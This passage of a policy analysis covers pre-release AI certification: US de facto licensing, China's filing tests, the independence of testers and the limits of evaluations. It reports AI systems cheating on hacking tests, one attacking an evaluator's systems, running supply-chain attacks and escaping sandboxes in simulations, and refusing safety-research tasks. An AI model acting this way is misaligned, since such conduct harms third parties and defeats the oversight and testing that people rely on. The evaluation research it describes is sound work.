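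In form, this resembled a negative list with two entries. But Anthropic needed official consent to restore the two models, so they were in effect subject to approval for those 18 days. The weeks of testing beforehand gave the company little protection because they had not produced a certificate with a set withdrawal procedure.

Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the bypass look minor. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders cannot check this against CAISI's own findings. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

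### GPT-5.6 and its list of customers

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model whose launch the US government asked an American company to restrict in advance. The request came from the White House's cyber and science offices, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened the model only to a small group, which its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports instead that the government had to clear each customer first. The accounts therefore differ on whether customers were registered with the government or needed its approval.

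CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given a "green light" for general release, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. However, OpenAI itself had spoken of a green light. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made many changes during its talks with officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries, according to Fortune (2026).

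For 13 days there was something like a positive list, but it was an unpublished list of customers. A hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 could not look up whether it was eligible or how to apply. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to it as a long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

### The framework that stayed private

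The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and on 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework, but an official told Axios that the administration had no duty to publicize everything unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would see the details.

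Later reports added little. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it in mid-October.

By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In September Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord that promises outside audits but sets up no government certification, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes.

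On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking, and its chief executive said the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic presented the delay as its own decision. While the framework stays secret, outsiders have little besides a developer's word to judge whether a delay is voluntary.

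### The dispute over de facto licensing

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing. He concedes that no single step creates such a system, but says that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The export controls on Anthropic put pressure on all other developers to comply with the voluntary part, because they now know what might follow a refusal. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

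Conner objects to letting one president restrict models under unpublished rules, though he does not object to stopping a dangerous model and allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Under such rules, officials could let one party's national committee have the newest model before an election and keep it from the other's. He wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

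The administration's reply is correct in the narrow sense that no licensing law required OpenAI to wait. But a developer deciding whether to wait will think mainly about what could happen if it doesn't, and Anthropic had just lost its flagship product worldwide within hours. By the earlier definitions, the administration was approving particular models case by case, without a rule, rather than licensing companies. It is much less certain how far the practice extends, because two models in one summer are a small sample. Neither company refused, so nobody knows what would have happened if one had.

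In a letter dated 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration about many of these gaps (U.S. Senate, 2026). Several of their nine questions concern matters that a certification statute would normally settle: the standard for restricting a model, the legal powers involved (which the June order leaves open), the officials who decide, and the developer's right to notice, a timetable and an appeal. The senators also asked how officials would tell an isolated bypass from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, which was the point in dispute over Fable. They asked about changes to a model that officials request informally while the developer faces an export control, and whether anyone keeps a record of them. The public has no way to find out whether Altman's "many changes" included any of this kind.

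Criticism has also come from the right. In August, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the framework's criteria, participants and trusted partners would all stay hidden.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to providers whose services have "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). In practice, this description fits almost any chatbot open to the public. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

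For older kinds of algorithm, filing is close to registration. Rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms, which pick what appears in a news feed, let a provider file up to ten working days after its service has started. For generative services, filing is a heavier procedure that amounts to approval. The provider assesses its own service, or hires someone to do so, and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there try it out before the application goes to the national regulator, and the provider opens the service to the public only after these steps. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the first approvals came through.

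The CAC publishes the names and providers of the services that have passed. It counted 302 services at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025, and the total has risen since. Applications that only call a listed model through a developer interface go through a lighter registration with the local office.

The register works as a closed list for services aimed at the public in mainland China. Authorities can order an unregistered provider to correct the breach, suspend its service, or have a foreign service blocked. The 2024 test standard also called for companies building on another company's model to choose one already filed, which extends the list to the models underlying finished chatbots.

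The Measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company could therefore run Heron for its own engineers without filing anything, even if Heron were the best hacking tool in the country, though it would need approval to offer the public a chatbot for children's homework. The Hugging Face breach began in this kind of internal use.

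### What the Chinese test measures

In early 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical criteria for the security assessment in a technical document, TC260-003. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including inciting subversion or separatism, as well as terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not include skill at cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.

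Assessors work from three banks of questions:

- A general bank holds at least 2,000 questions across all the risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 for review by people, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- Another bank holds at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse. In a sample of at least 300, it must refuse at least 95%.
- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer guards against excessive caution. In a sample of the same size, it may refuse no more than 5%.

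Without the last of these, a provider could pass the refusal test with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything sensitive. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document in November 2025 and still uses question banks and pass rates. The figures here are from the 2024 document.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, much of this is first-party work, since the provider writes or pays for the questions and marks the answers. Officials' own trials are the main check on a provider that chooses easy questions. The pass rates also suit ordinary content better than catastrophic risks. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable if the harm is an offensive paragraph. But someone seeking instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer, and a model that refuses 95% of such questions still answers one in 20.

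### How the two compare

| | United States, June to August 2026 | China |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | Risk categories, sizes of question banks and pass rates |
| Main subject of the tests | Cyberattack skill and ways round safeguards | Political, discriminatory and otherwise unlawful content |
| Reasons for refusal | None published | None published, as the register shows only successes |
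| Appeal | None under the June order | None in the 2023 Measures, though general administrative law offers remedies in principle |
| Time taken | 18 days for Fable 5, and 13 days from preview to release for GPT-5.6 | No deadline in the 2023 Measures; over five months for Ernie Bot |
| Model on no list | Lawful, as there is no list of models | Barred from public services, allowed in-house |

Carvao sees the same institutional pattern in both countries, but warns that the Chinese system is deeply tied to information control. China has published criteria and a register, but mostly tests for the wrong thing if the aim is a closed list that guards against catastrophic harm. American evaluators do test for dangerous abilities, but they do not publish their criteria and have not published their results since June.

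Some American secrecy is easy to defend, because published test questions would help developers train their models to the test and detailed results on hacking could help attackers. The same reasoning may justify hiding the exact pass mark, though China's example suggests that a government can publish pass marks without publishing the questions. It does not justify hiding who decides, how long a decision takes or how to contest one. Both countries also do poorly at explaining refusals. A developer whose model fails learns only what officials choose to tell it, and its competitors learn nothing that would help them avoid the same fault.

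The United States reviews models faster than China. IBM's chief executive, whom Carvao quotes, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", and both American reviews did. Both also took less than the 30 days assumed in the earlier worked example, although the 13 days for GPT-5.6 exclude any testing before the preview. Ernie Bot's wait is a poor guide to the Chinese average, because much of it fell before the Measures took effect. But the American pace depended on having very few models to review. Two cabinet secretaries took part in the talks over GPT-5.6, which they could not do for the hundreds of services on China's register.

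## Whether private testers can be competent and independent

The third premise of the argument for a closed list is that enough competent and independent testers exist. Cabinet secretaries can negotiate over two models in a summer, but a certification regime needs people who test models routinely.

### Who tests frontier models now

A handful of private organisations test models before release, alongside CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) shows how they divide the work. SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Pattern Labs, now trading as Irregular, tests a model's hacking skills. METR examines whether a model could automate AI research, copy itself without permission or sabotage its users' work. Apollo Research looks for covert and deceptive behaviour. A certificate covering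 all these subjects would need several testers, or one that hired the others.

Testers work fast. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR spent two weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Britain's institute received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. A tester who finds something alarming on the fifth day has little time to confirm it, and the developer has even less time to fix it.

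Developers also influence what the public learns about test results. The Future of Life Institute describes one arrangement in which evaluators may publish their findings only after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted them, and in which the company wrote its own summary of the main results.

OpenAI has given outside testers more access since the Hugging Face breach. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Depending on the task, these testers can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers responsible. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's earlier practice, which began with GPT-4. Outside teams used their own methods to test an early version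 of a model and reported on a particular ability, such as planning laboratory work.

Apollo will examine selected models, some of them unreleased, to judge whether they could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings. Goodfire's part comes close to first-party work under the ISO/IEC definitions. OpenAI promises public reports from this programme but has not said that any of the four may delay a release.

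OpenAI connects the agreements to the September accord between AI companies and President Trump, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among its signatories. The accord is voluntary and provides for both internal and outside auditors. On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December, less than four weeks away, to hire external safety auditors. No federal rule defined who qualified, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring the auditor it expected to be most lenient.

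A competent tester must be able to run dangerous tests safely. According to an ITPro headline, Irregular was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. An accreditor would therefore need to inspect a tester's networks as well as its question sets.

### How much an auditor has to see

A tester can certify only what it has been able to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

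At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 remove further assumptions, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out deception by the company about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

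Suppose Heron's developer claims its filter stops 99% of requests for attack code. An auditor with limited access can send the filter a thousand such requests and count the failures, but has to trust the developer to give customers the same filter. With deeper access, the auditor could read the configuration, interview the engineers and look for internal tests in which the filter did worse. But a developer determined to cheat could still keep a damaging test out of the records, and nobody can yet perform the kind of audit that would rule this out.

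According to the paper, auditors may need access to the model's internal workings, information about its training process and the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. Developers have good reasons to worry about this, since a leak could give their methods to a rival or their model weights to a hostile government. One solution is to let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another is to have an AI system analyse material that no outsider may see and report only its conclusions to the auditor, who would then have to trust that system.

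Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. A list of approved models fits poorly with this approach, since a careless company might have one well-tested model and the list would show only that model.

Several of the paper's contributors work for Apollo, METR and Transluce, which stand to gain from a larger market for audits. Their admission that the two highest levels are out of reach runs against that interest, so it deserves some weight. For the third premise, this means today's testers can catch mistakes and overconfidence at a cooperative developer but can't promise to catch fraud.

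### Licences, accreditation and a standards body

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government would license testers based on plans they submit. An applicant to become an IVO would tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security which benchmarks and methods it will use, how it will get faults corrected, how it will update its methods for new models, and what qualifications its staff have. The U.S. House text allows a licence only if the Under Secretary finds that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. An IVO may hire specialists for parts of the work but remains responsible for all of it.

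Once a developer retains an IVO, the IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. Each report must disclose any material limit on the IVO's access. The developer has 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether they are adequate. A developer that withholds access risks a fine of up to $1 million a day.

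The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departs too far from it or loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model that the IVO verified turns out to lack acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

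That defence would encourage IVOs to send the Under Secretary very long reports. An IVO that lists every conceivable fault can use the defence whatever happens, while one that reports only the faults it considers serious risks being left without it.

Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers without fixing one testing method in statute. Competition should improve methods, as it does in other trades, but because the developer picks its IVO, verifiers will also compete to please developers. The bill leaves the rules on conflicts of interest and funding to later regulations. It does bar developers from making payment depend on the result of a separate annual audit, which checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. Even then, a disappointed developer could hire a different auditor the next year.

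The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing regulations, and the duty to retain an IVO begins no sooner than a year after the first suitable licence. If the regulations took the full 180 days, developers would have about a year and a half before they needed an IVO. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the scheme depends on the Under Secretary, yet the bill creates that post in a single line of its definitions.

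Singapore has chosen to accredit testers through its AI Tester Accreditation Programme. In 2025 it also ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers. The pilot covered finished applications, such as a tool for hospital staff, and a firm that tests those well may know nothing about chemical weapons. Accreditation works best where a settled method exists, because the accreditor can then watch a laboratory follow it, but testers are still developing methods for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models.

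Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must join FINRA and pay for it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. An AI version could hire specialists at market salaries and revise its tests faster than a ministry. (Whether the US constitution allows a private body such powers is a separate matter.)

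FINRA, however, has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can do it much damage by objecting to a decision. In a body with five large members, each might supply a fifth of the budget and much of the technical knowledge. Government would have to fix the fees by law and keep members' employees out of individual decisions.

Brundage and colleagues draw on a different financial regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The board inspects the auditors who check companies' accounts. An AI equivalent would accredit testers, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Such a body suits certification better than one that developers belong to, because it would decide who may certify.

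State law may require audits before federal law does. Illinois SB 315 contains an audit duty, and *Congress moves at tech pace* lists it among the existing state laws that the July FRONTIER Act would displace. The November revision spares stricter state laws, so Illinois's duty might survive alongside a federal one, and a developer could need two audits.

### What happens when the plant pays its auditor

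The best evidence on how payment affects auditors' independence comes from audits of polluting factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain plants had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative to this arrangement over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

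The researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants in their sample for the new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. As a "back-check", independent engineers returned to measure the same pollutant again for a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

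Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which honest error would not explain. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

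Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when the central pool paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing better auditors.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or central payment without either. Gujarat's auditors also had a much easier task, since a second engineer with a probe could establish the right answer within weeks. An auditor who wanted to keep a client had to lie about soot, whereas an AI tester decides how hard to push a model before concluding that it can't help with a weapon, and can favour a client by stopping a little early. If anything, that makes the Gujarat result more worrying for AI, because stopping early leaves no false number for anybody to find.

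Even a tester that is not paid by developers depends on them for access to models. In 2025 METR had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it did use free model access and free computing credits. A tester needs early access to evaluate a model before release, so a developer can punish an unwelcome report by giving its next model to a different tester.

### When certifiers rely on the manufacturer

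Two well-known cases show that certification can fail even where the law requires it. The first is the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work. This is reasonable, because those employees know the aircraft and the FAA could never hire enough engineers to replace them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual without understanding this change. One MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, each after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and 346 people died in total. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots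 had deceived the FAA group.

A House committee that investigated the crashes cited Boeing's own 2016 survey, in which 39% of the employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Congress tightened the system in 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to approve these employees individually.

The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act would be separate firms, which removes the crudest form of this conflict. Regulators' loss of knowledge is harder to avoid. Officials who only read other people's conclusions gradually lose the ability to spot errors in them, and they may not know which changes to a product matter. A regulator that relies on private testers needs some staff who test models themselves.

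The second failure involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. European law required certification by a private firm that the manufacturer chose and paid. The German firm TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. PIP hid the industrial silicone before inspections. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010.

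Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left it to national law to decide when a certifier must compensate patients. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to other women in 2021. EU rules now require surprise audits at least once every five years.

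PIP deceived a certifier that, much like an auditor at AAL-1, saw only what the company chose to show it. Checking the company's invoices would have been an easy remedy. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be checking computing logs, where an auditor could find a training run or a test that the company had not mentioned.

American patients of a future PIP would fare worse than Schmitt under the rules that the July FRONTIER Act would apply to victims of AI catastrophes. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk materialises. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Negligence would not be enough, and a company that lost a billion dollars of property could not sue the IVO at all.

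Testers may need some protection from liability. A firm with assets of $20 million can't pay for a $100 billion disaster, and the threat of bankruptcy might drive every sensible firm out of the business. But full immunity also removes liability for the part of the loss that a tester could pay or insure. A cap on liability, set for instance at the amount of cover that insurers will sell, would keep some pressure on testers without making them liable for more than they could pay.

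### Five clients and a few testers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while a frontier regime might have five developers and four or five qualified testers. Some of the remedies would carry over to this smaller market better than others.

Developers could easily afford to fund testing through a central pool. If five developers each paid in $20 million a year, the pool would raise $100 million annually. A company large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so its contribution would be no more than about 0.6% of that. The bill already has the government collect fees from developers to run a register of developers, so a testing levy would need little new administration.

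Back-checks may work even better here than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the tested model and a second team can repeat the test under the same conditions, whereas smoke disperses. The number of clients doesn't matter much, because the authority rechecks individual results. If it repeats a random fifth of them, a tester who has shaded ten results has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8^10). The July bill would give the Under Secretary the necessary power to order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, but wouldn't require its regular use. Rechecking is less useful for matters of judgement, such as whether a determined group could get round Heron's safeguards.

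Random assignment is more difficult. It can't work if only one organisation can test for biological dangers, and developers would object to a tester who had recently seen another developer's secrets. Fixed terms would provide part of the benefit. A tester appointed for three years, whom the developer can't dismiss, needn't worry about renewal until near the end of the term, or at all if the law forbids reappointment.

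Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between testers and developers, in either direction. Such rules have greater drawbacks here than in a large profession, because many of the people best able to examine a frontier model have built one, and much of what they know about current methods would be out of date after a two-year wait. A rule that barred former employees from testing their old company's models, but let them test its rivals', would exclude fewer people.

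The threat to revoke a licence is weakest in a small market. Removing one of four testers would cut testing capacity by a quarter and, under a closed list, delay new models for everyone, so officials would hesitate to do it and testers would know that. Smaller penalties would be more believable, such as repaying a fee or losing permission to test one subject. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation to include endorsements for particular specialities, which would make it possible to withdraw permission for a single subject.

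The July bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. The first report would come too late to help in designing the market, but later ones might show whether it had shrunk to one or two firms.

### Government testers and political pressure

There are so few developers that the government could do the testing itself. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports on principles that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released in October. Representative Josh Gottheimer objects that private testers lack capacity and security clearances. His objection is strongest for weapons-related testing. A private biologist may not know which missing step has stopped a terrorist group from making a pathogen, and officials can't tell someone without a clearance.

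Neither problem is permanent. The US government already clears employees of private defence contractors, and it could clear a few dozen testers, though not in the weeks before a December deadline. Private testers' capacity grows with funding, and government also has to compete with developers for specialists, on civil-service pay. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will be skilled and fast enough.

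The main reply to Gottheimer is that a president who wants a favoured company's model released, or a critic's model stopped, has less direct control over a private tester than over a government one. CAISI's experience in 2026, including the pause in its public reports, shows how easily an administration can put political pressure on a government tester.

Using private testers reduces political control over testing but doesn't remove it. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who issues and revokes IVO licences. Expert panels may advise on revocation but can't prevent it. A private tester that embarrassed the White House could lose its business, and a court might hesitate to overturn the decision because some grounds for revocation are matters of judgement, such as whether the tester's methods have become obsolete. Where the law permits, giving the licensing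 official a long fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct, would reduce this risk.

A regime could also use both kinds of tester. Government would handle questions that need classified information and private testers the rest, with some overlap so each could catch what the other missed. The earlier worked example, in which one review stopped half of all dangerous models and wrongly refused 2% of harmless ones, gives a rough idea of the value of overlap. Two such reviews, carried out during the same 30 days by testers who could each refuse the model, would together stop 75% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse about 4% of harmless ones if the testers' errors were unrelated. With a $100 billion loss, the gain per model rises from $500 million to $750 million and the cost, excluding the second tester's fee, from $399 million to about $496 million. The net benefit rises from about $100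 million to about $250 million.

Two testers' errors would probably be related, because testers read the same research, borrow each other's question sets and hire each other's staff. A developer can also mislead both with the same document. If the second tester misses exactly what the first one missed, the developer pays another fee but no more problems are found. For a second tester to add much, the authority would have to require it to use its own methods and, ideally, to work without seeing the first tester's report.

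## What a test before release can show

Hiring a second tester helps only if the tests themselves can find what matters. The argument for a closed list assumes, as its second premise, that tests before release can tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones. A tester may be asking any of three questions, and Heron, the hypothetical model that is good at finding software flaws, illustrates them:

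- *Capability*: can Heron take over a well-defended company network when skilled people do their best to make it succeed?
- *Propensity*: does Heron attack computers that nobody asked it to attack?
- *Safeguards*: can a determined user get attack code out of the version on sale?

Heron could do well on one question and badly on another, and each question has to be tested on a different version of the model. Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying abilities, and Fable 5.1, which has more safeguards, to see what ordinary customers would get.

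### What the model can do

In a capability test, the tester sets tasks with checkable answers, switches off the safeguards and tries to get the model to perform as well as it can. This effort, called elicitation, includes giving the model suitable software tools, enough computing time and several attempts.

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a demanding test of this kind, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It used Zero Energy, a fictional research company's simulated network, which AISI built with a security firm and in which it planted no route for an attacker to find. Each model began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never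 succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would do this less than one time in 20. However, the conditions favoured the models. A setup error gave them more access than AISI intended, no human defenders were watching, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work in the simulation. The result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small, hardened network under those conditions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

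A certifier would pass GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but the pass would mean only that these testers, with these tools and this much time, didn't get the model to succeed. AISI treats its results as minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could raise the score.

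Test results depend heavily on how long the model is given. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run at 40 hours would have recorded at least six of its 11 successes as failures. Private testers who get a week or two with a model have to set such limits. After release, many more people work with the model for much longer, and programmers write better tools for it, so a model that failed a test in spring may pass it in autumn with the same weights.

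Specialists also misjudge how soon tests will become too easy. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Making a test safer can make it less informative. AISI used to give models internet access during some hacking tests because an attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after models used that access against real people in July, AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter controls. Zero Energy ran with the internet off, but a criminal would have access. The containment rules that seem necessary after the Hugging Face breach will therefore probably make capability tests understate the danger somewhat.

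A test can also overstate a model's ability, because the model can reach the right answer by cheating. All the frontier models in one UK AISI study tried to cheat on hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One model, working on a task that a setup mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. AISI calls its counts of cheating attempts lower bounds, since its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Someone therefore has to read the records of a run before counting it as a success.

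Testers can't let anyone build a biological weapon, so they rely on substitute tasks and expert opinion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of one such exercise from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours to work on a problem with the model's help. Of the 16 people working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model, and 14 of the 16 working on rare earths thought the same. But graders never scored a submission above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

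Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the company's second biological threshold, which concerns whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what score would have crossed the threshold and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A developer can settle this by judgement, but a certifier whose refusal keeps a product off the market needs to write down the pass mark before seeing the score.

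### What the model tends to do

Propensity tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave, repeat this many times with variations, and count how often it does. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI asked it to complete hacking exercises and watched for attacks outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the surroundings, so nothing the model did could hurt anyone. AISI also turned off the filters that normally block attacks, to see what the model would attempt.

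GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people will install, in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It invented identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Two earlier OpenAI models did this less often.

AISI designed these scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary office work is surely far lower than 29.2%. Rates of this kind are most useful for comparing models that face the same scenarios. Anthropic tested several models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment), where most of the tasks could be solved only by getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used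 credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still more than 50 scenarios, and all three models would fail a standard that allowed no escapes.

A test that finds no bad behaviour can still be ambiguous. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes a test of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The team found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused the work, so the team could not see whether they would have done those tasks honestly.

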